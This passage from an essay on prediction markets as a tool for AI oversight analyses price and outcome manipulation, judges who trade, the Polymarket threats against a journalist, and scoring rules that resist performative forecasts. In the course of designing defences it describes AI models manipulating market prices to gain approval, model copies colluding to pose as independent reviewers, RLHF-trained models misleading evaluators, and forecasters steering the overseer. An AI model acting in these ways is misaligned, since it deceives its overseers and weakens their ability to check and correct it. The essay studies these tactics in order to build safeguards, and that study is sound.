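Other traders can provide protection more cheaply. Whoever moves the price back to 0.8 expects to earn the $8.65 that the AI loses, which is more than four times what the original check earned. If a trader could find out for $2 whether the push was honest, investigating would pay whenever the chance of manipulation was above 23%. Hanson and Oprea's argument therefore applies here, provided traders know the AI has a motive. Knowledge Problem's blog post *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend*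 likewise treats the manipulator's losses as a subsidy for informed traders, but notes that it is hard to distinguish a manipulator from someone who honestly disagrees.

The correction also has to come before the overseer acts on the price. An AI that pushes the price down just before the deadline leaves other traders no time to respond. The overseer could close the market at a random time or use the average price over several days, so that the AI would have to keep the price low for longer. She could also limit how far one trade can move the price.

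For an AI in training, the losses from trading and the benefits of approval may both be changes in reward. If approval adds 10 to its reward and the push subtracts 8.65 on average, training will favour manipulation. The developer can change these numbers, but it is simpler to bar the AI from trading on its own work. This rule does not cover other copies of the model, which may also favour that work. If ten copies pushed the price down in small steps, they could easily look like ten reviewers who had independently found the report sound.

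Wang and Yu say it is an open problem whether a market maker could distinguish traders who want profit from traders who want a particular outcome. Unlike a public exchange, an overseer who runs her own market can choose who trades and how much money they start with. She could reserve some of that money for a different model whose only job is to investigate suspicious price changes.

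## Changing the verdict instead of predicting it

Outcome manipulation means changing the event or verdict that a market is supposed to predict. It makes money through the market itself, whereas price manipulation usually loses money and so needs an outside motive. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) gave what they believed to be the first formal analysis of outcome manipulation in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*. Their traders are employees who bet on whether a project will finish on time and can also speed it up or delay it.

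Contracts on an overseer's verdict are more exposed than most to traders changing the outcome, because the outcome is a person's belief. Traders only have to change the overseer's mind, rather than delay a project, for example, and the oversight schemes invite them to send her arguments.

The trader who moved the price of "plagiarised" from 0.5 to 0.8 holds 138.6 shares, so raising the chance of that verdict by ten percentage points is worth 138.6 × 0.1 = 13.9 to them on average. They have already paid for the shares, so the cost doesn't reduce this gain. They gain the same amount whether they show the overseer the copied book or a forged one, as long as both raise the chance of the verdict equally.

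A larger liquidity parameter b makes price manipulation more expensive, but it also lets traders hold more shares, which gives them more to gain from changing the verdict. At b = 10.4, the same price move leaves the trader with 14.4 shares, so raising the probability of the verdict they bet on by ten points is worth 1.44. At b = 1,200, roughly what it took to deter an AI with $1,000 riding on approval, the same increase is worth 166.

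Random audits give traders more reason to influence the verdict once they know which cases have been drawn. If the overseer audits one case in 20 and multiplies the payments by 20, ten points are still worth 13.9 on average before the draw, but 277 once traders know that she has drawn the case. She should therefore collect the evidence on every case before the draw and keep the draw secret until she has given her verdicts.

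Rival traders don't necessarily cancel each other out. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, optimists hold shares that pay if the project succeeds and work to help it, while pessimists work to hold it back. With two equally cautious traders, the net effect pulls the probability toward 0.5, though never past it, because effort achieves more when the odds are close to even. An effort that doubles the odds raises a probability of 0.5 by 17 points but a probability of 0.1 by only 8, so the trader whose own estimate is nearer 0.5 tries harder. If this carries over to verdicts, clear cases will look less clear to the overseer than they should. However, the model assumes that pushing is equally easy in both directions, and an overseer would hope to be easier to push toward the truth.

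Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for payment rules that give traders no reason to harm the sponsor. For instance, a market on whether a company will release a product may reward traders for sabotaging the release. They described every proper scoring rule that avoids this, and proved that with n traders, this protection makes the sponsor pay on the order of n times as much in the worst case.

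A simple example shows why the cost might grow this way. If a trader holds 138.6 shares that pay when the product fails, the company can remove the temptation to sabotage it by giving that trader 138.6 free shares that pay when it succeeds. Everyone else who could both bet and sabotage would need free shares too. For ten people that could cost 1,386, while an ordinary LMSR at b = 100 costs at most 69.3 however many people trade.

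This approach also requires a sponsor who knows which outcome she wants. A company wants its product released, but an overseer wants "plagiarised" if the work is copied and "original" if it isn't. If the overseer pays everyone a bonus for one verdict, they all have a reason to argue for it.

### Bettors and the people who settle their bets

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had landed near the city of Beit Shemesh. He didn't know that people had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The trading came to $14 million, according to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*. The contract would have settled as "no" if the explosion had come from fragments of an Israeli interceptor.

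Bettors first wrote to Fabian asking for that correction. One offered a colleague of his a share of the winnings for persuading him to make it. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* that they then threatened to kill him if he didn't rewrite the story. One of them said $900,000 was at stake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the threats frightened Fabian enough that he considered revising the story, but he stood by it and went to the police. ReadWrite's *Death threats over Polymarket bet spark scrutiny* reports that Polymarket banned the accounts involved and promised to give their details to the authorities.

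The bettors in this case had to find the judge and pressure him, but Polymarket's formal dispute procedure lets bettors be the judges. It hands disputed contracts to a service called UMA, where each person's vote is weighted by how many of UMA's digital tokens they own. A Wall Street Journal analysis, which appears in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the contract in more than 300 disputes over a year, or nearly one in five. The ten largest token holders usually had more than half the votes.

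A stake doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly. The foundation behind UMA told the Journal that it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. But in March 2025 a single participant used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract questionably, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). UMA also fines people who vote with the minority, to push voters toward the right answer, but someone who expects the largest holders to be wrong does best by voting with them.

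Many of these disputes are about wording. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last week of May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Traders had staked over $60 million on whether it would sell any by 31 May, and they disagreed about whether a sale made before the deadline counts if it could only be confirmed afterwards. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar argument over whether an interim agreement amounted to "permanent" peace. By July the settlement process was the subject of a lawsuit, as *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports. Disputes are rare on Polymarket because most of its questions have plain answers, but an overseer who asks whether a research plan is sound should expect disputes far more often.

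A precise question isn't always safe from manipulation either. Bulusu (2026), in *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds*, reports that researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University found odd movements in the price of bitcoin itself just as five-minute contracts on it settled.

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das analyze what happens when judges trade in a market scoring rule. Alice and Bob each have some evidence and vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of their votes. Alice trades first, and Bob may trade after her. If he doesn't, he votes honestly.

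If Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice collude without communicating. With b = 100 and an opening price of 0.5, Alice moves the price to 0.8. Bob then moves it to 1, and both vote 1 regardless of Bob's evidence. Together they take the sponsor's entire subsidy of 69.3, with 47.0 going to Alice and 22.3 to Bob. Alice stops at 0.8 because at any higher price Bob would earn more by voting against her.

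Alice goes back to giving her real forecast only if Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market. In one example, the probability that he stays out must be at least 83% when each judge's evidence is right 60% of the time, and at least 96% when it is right 90% of the time. The model has only two traders who vote, so these figures won't carry over exactly, but they are a good argument for banning judges from trading altogether.

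### Explanation and tampering

An overseer can easily forbid bribes and threats, but it is harder to say which arguments she should forbid, since the purpose of the market is to get traders to change her mind. Three possible tests are whether what the trader tells her is true, whether it still persuades her after she hears a rebuttal, and whether she would approve of how it influenced her if she knew everything relevant.

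Suppose three traders hold "plagiarised" shares. The first shows the overseer the book that a novel copies. The second, in a different case, shows her five matching chapters but leaves out the folk tale that explains most of the resemblance. The third tells her that only a reader with her sharp eye could have spotted the copying.

| What the trader does | Is it true? | Does the effect survive rebuttal? | Would she approve if fully informed? |
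|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows a real but selective source | Yes | Not if someone mentions the folk tale | No |
| Flatters her | Perhaps | Perhaps, as there is little to refute | Probably not |

Truth is the easiest of these to check, and checking it rules out forgeries but not the selective source. Rebuttal catches the selective source if somebody knows about the folk tale and has a reason to mention it. Rebuttal works less well on flattery, because there is no fact to correct and she may already have warmed to the argument by the time another trader points out the compliment.

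The overseer's informed approval comes closest to what people mean by honest persuasion, but it is the hardest to use. Nobody can tell her everything, and whoever chooses what to tell her could manipulate that judgment too. If she has been flattered, she may also approve of having listened to the flatterer. It would be safer for her to write down, before any trading, which kinds of influence she accepts.

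A more practical test compares how well a method of persuasion works for true conclusions and for false ones. The overseer's staff could plant cases with known answers among the real ones. If praising the overseer raises the chance of a "plagiarised" verdict from 0.05 to 0.15 for copied and original novels alike, the praise gives her no information about copying, but a holder of 138.6 shares gains 13.9 either way. Showing her a genuine source raises that chance only when there is a source to show. Selective evidence would fall in between, depending on how often original novels share scenes with older books. The test measures a method's average effect, so it can't show that a particular argument is legitimate, and planted cases may be easier than real ones.

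The evidence on judges suggests that they need such tests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on a reward that reflects human approval. Models trained this way to answer questions and write programs learned to exploit human evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the models' output was wrong.

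The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, evaluators often marked themselves unsure because the model, which was not rewarded for explaining itself, gave unconvincing explanations.

This is a serious warning for verdict markets, because a trader who already holds shares is also rewarded when one particular answer is approved. The result for the perfect reward is a little more encouraging, since it suggests that the misleading behavior came from the reward and not from the ability to answer well. An overseer needs convincing explanations of correct answers, and neither reward was given for exactly that.

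The school mathematics trial, which used one-sided advisers, showed that AI judges have a similar weakness. In neither experiment could an opposing trader profit by exposing the mistake.

### When the forecast shapes the verdict

A trader who sends the overseer nothing can still influence her if she sees the price. Suppose that she leans toward whatever the market predicts, so that a forecast of p makes the probability of a "plagiarised" verdict

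$$f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3\,p.$$

The only honest forecast here, meaning one that is still right after she has seen it, is 0.70, since 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.70. The table shows a single forecaster's expected earnings at b = 100, starting from 0.5.

| Forecast | Actual chance of the verdict | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 4.9 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 8.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 9.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 6.0 |

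The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.80, although the true chance after that report is 0.73. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate, but it makes the verdict more predictable, and a proper scoring rule gives a higher average score when the outcome is easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that this is the normal result. Write S(p, q) for the expected score from saying p when the true probability is q, and G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecast. At the honest forecast, a small exaggeration costs almost nothing in accuracy, because the ordinary score is at its peak there. Only the effect on the verdict remains:

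$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S\bigl(p,f(p)\bigr) = f'(p)\,G'(p) \quad\text{where } p=f(p).$$

For the logarithmic score, G′(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = 0.5. In the example the slope is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.25, so raising the forecast increases the expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have exactly one honest forecast but a dishonest one has a higher expected score. If the overseer's response is a smooth function drawn at random, then under mild conditions the best forecast is almost never honest, except possibly at the extremes.

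The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the verdict. Under the quadratic score, the error is at most that influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. If each extra point of forecast shifts the verdict by 0.3 points, the error can't exceed 15 points. The error is therefore small when the overseer reacts only slightly to the price.

A judge who adopts the price as her verdict is very vulnerable to a forecaster that changes the verdict instead of predicting it. In her case f(p) = p, and every forecast is honest because it comes true. The forecaster can report either 0 or 1 and collect the full 69.3, even if it has never looked at the novel.

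Partial deference can also make more than one forecast honest. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published. The logarithmic score gives an honest 10% the same expected score as an honest 90%, so the AI has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely.

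For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes. In the running example, an exponential rule of this kind can keep the error to one point, but it makes accuracy about 150 times as valuable at a probability of 2/3 as at 1/2. They proved that any rule with this guarantee must make accuracy much more valuable at some probabilities than at others, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. Chan (2022) reached a more hopeful result in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, where a simple class of rules removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with audits.

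Another way out is to stop paying for predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proved that ordinary scoring rules fail quite generally when forecasts affect outcomes, then proposed to estimate how far the forecast is from the probability it brings about. This takes several outcomes instead of one. If n judges see the same forecast p and a share s of them say "plagiarised", the forecaster's penalty is

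$$(s-p)^2 - \frac{s(1-s)}{n-1}.$$

The second term removes, on average, the part of the gap that comes from chance disagreement among the judges. In the example, the average penalty is 0.0049 for a forecast of 0.80 and zero for the honest forecast of 0.70, so the forecaster does better by being honest. An overseer with a panel of judges could use this penalty if the judges decide independently. It doesn't help the overseer choose among several honest forecasts, because the average penalty is zero for all of them.

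How a developer trains the predictor also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, training leads to honest forecasts if each update treats the verdict as fixed and adjusts only the forecast, as ordinary training on past verdicts does. Hudson (2025) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model may still learn to steer people, for example if it searches for the forecast with the highest score, or if developers keep whichever models score best.

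### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson proposes making predictors compete. The motivating example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right for these patients. A predictor that maximises its score will predict exactly 70%, so they won't get the extra care.

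The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment, and choose the treatment with the lower predicted risk. If the predictor is honest, the patient gets extra care, and the predictor's average logarithmic score is −0.50 because a 20% risk leaves some uncertainty. If it falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the patient doesn't get it. The predictor's average score then rises to −0.33, because the 90% risk of death without extra care leaves less uncertainty, and nobody tests its false claim.

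With joint scoring, the hospital asks at least two predictors and pays each one its own score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_j).$$

Here s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, applied to the forecasts for the chosen treatment. If two predictors agree, both earn zero whether the patient is easy or hard to predict, so neither gains by steering the hospital. Suppose one claims a 95% risk with extra care and the other honestly says 20%. The hospital believes the more favourable forecast and gives the care. On average, the honest predictor then earns 1.9 and the liar loses 1.9.

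Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can do this. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, competition made forecasts more accurate, improved decisions, and removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

The same payment helps an overseer who merely looks at the forecasts. Suppose two predictors both forecast 0.70 and she reacts to their average as before. If one switches to 0.80, the chance of a "plagiarised" verdict rises to 0.715, and at b = 100 that predictor loses 2.0 on average by switching. A lone predictor gained 1.3 from the same exaggeration.

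Protection is weaker when traders take turns. An LMSR trader also earns the difference between two scores, but the overseer reacts to the last price, so each trader profits by proving the previous one wrong. If every trader acts as though nobody will trade afterwards, the price in the example goes from 0.50 to about 0.80, then 0.60, 0.76 and 0.65. It gradually settles near 0.70, but it wouldn't if the overseer reacted somewhat more strongly. Oesterheld and colleagues found that market forecasts end up close to honest when each trader has little weight in the price.

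Hudson's theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. This is a large assumption for informed oversight, where one AI often knows something the others don't. A predictor that knows more than its rival expects to win, and to win by the most where the rival is most mistaken, so it may steer the overseer toward the option the rival understands least. The predictors must also actually compete. Two copies of one model that both want a plan approved can give the same false forecast and both score zero, the same as if they had been honest. Hudson lists unequal information as a problem for further work, though slightly different forecasts from a single model caused no problems in the simulation.

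### Protecting the judge

Keeping the judge's identity secret would have protected Fabian, whose name was on the story. Yeung and colleagues proposed hidden jurors to keep traders from betting on jurors' personal biases. Secrecy also makes it hard to bribe or threaten jurors or to tailor flattery to them. Jurors' identities should be secret only from the traders. UMA's voters are mostly anonymous to everyone, which makes it hard to know who has a stake in the vote. An overseer can hide the judges' names from traders and still require the judges to declare their holdings to her.

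Secrecy may do little to protect an AI judge, since a trader with a copy of the model can try thousands of messages on it and send the one that works best.

Hiding the forecast until the judge has decided keeps it from influencing the verdict. In the running example, f(p) would become a constant, and the ordinary LMSR would reward honesty again. The organisers of the Van Nostrand trial did something like this when they removed predictions from the comments she read. This isn't a perfect screen, because a large amount of evidence for plagiarism still shows which way the traders are betting.

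The judge also gives up information, since the price may reflect things no trader could put into words. She can get that information back by recording a verdict, settling the market on it, and only then looking at the price. If the price surprises her, she can still change her decision about the novel, but not the payments. Someone else can use the prices to choose which cases she studies, as long as they don't tell her why they chose them.

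A rebuttal requires someone with a reason to offer it. In an LMSR, the other side of every trade is a program that doesn't argue, so if all the traders hold "plagiarised" shares, none of them gains by mentioning the folk tale. But if the market stays open after the evidence comes in, a new trader can profit from rebutting it. Suppose the matching chapters have pushed the price to 0.80, and a newcomer knows the folk tale will lower the chance of a "plagiarised" verdict to 0.20. At b = 100, the newcomer can expect to earn 83.2 by first selling "plagiarised" shares and then telling the judge about the folk tale.

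This works only if traders can see and check the evidence before the judge decides, and if the deadline for new evidence comes before the deadline for replies. Cross-examination would help against invented sources. If the only trader who knows enough to reply already holds "plagiarised" shares, the judge will hear about the folk tale only if she thinks to ask.
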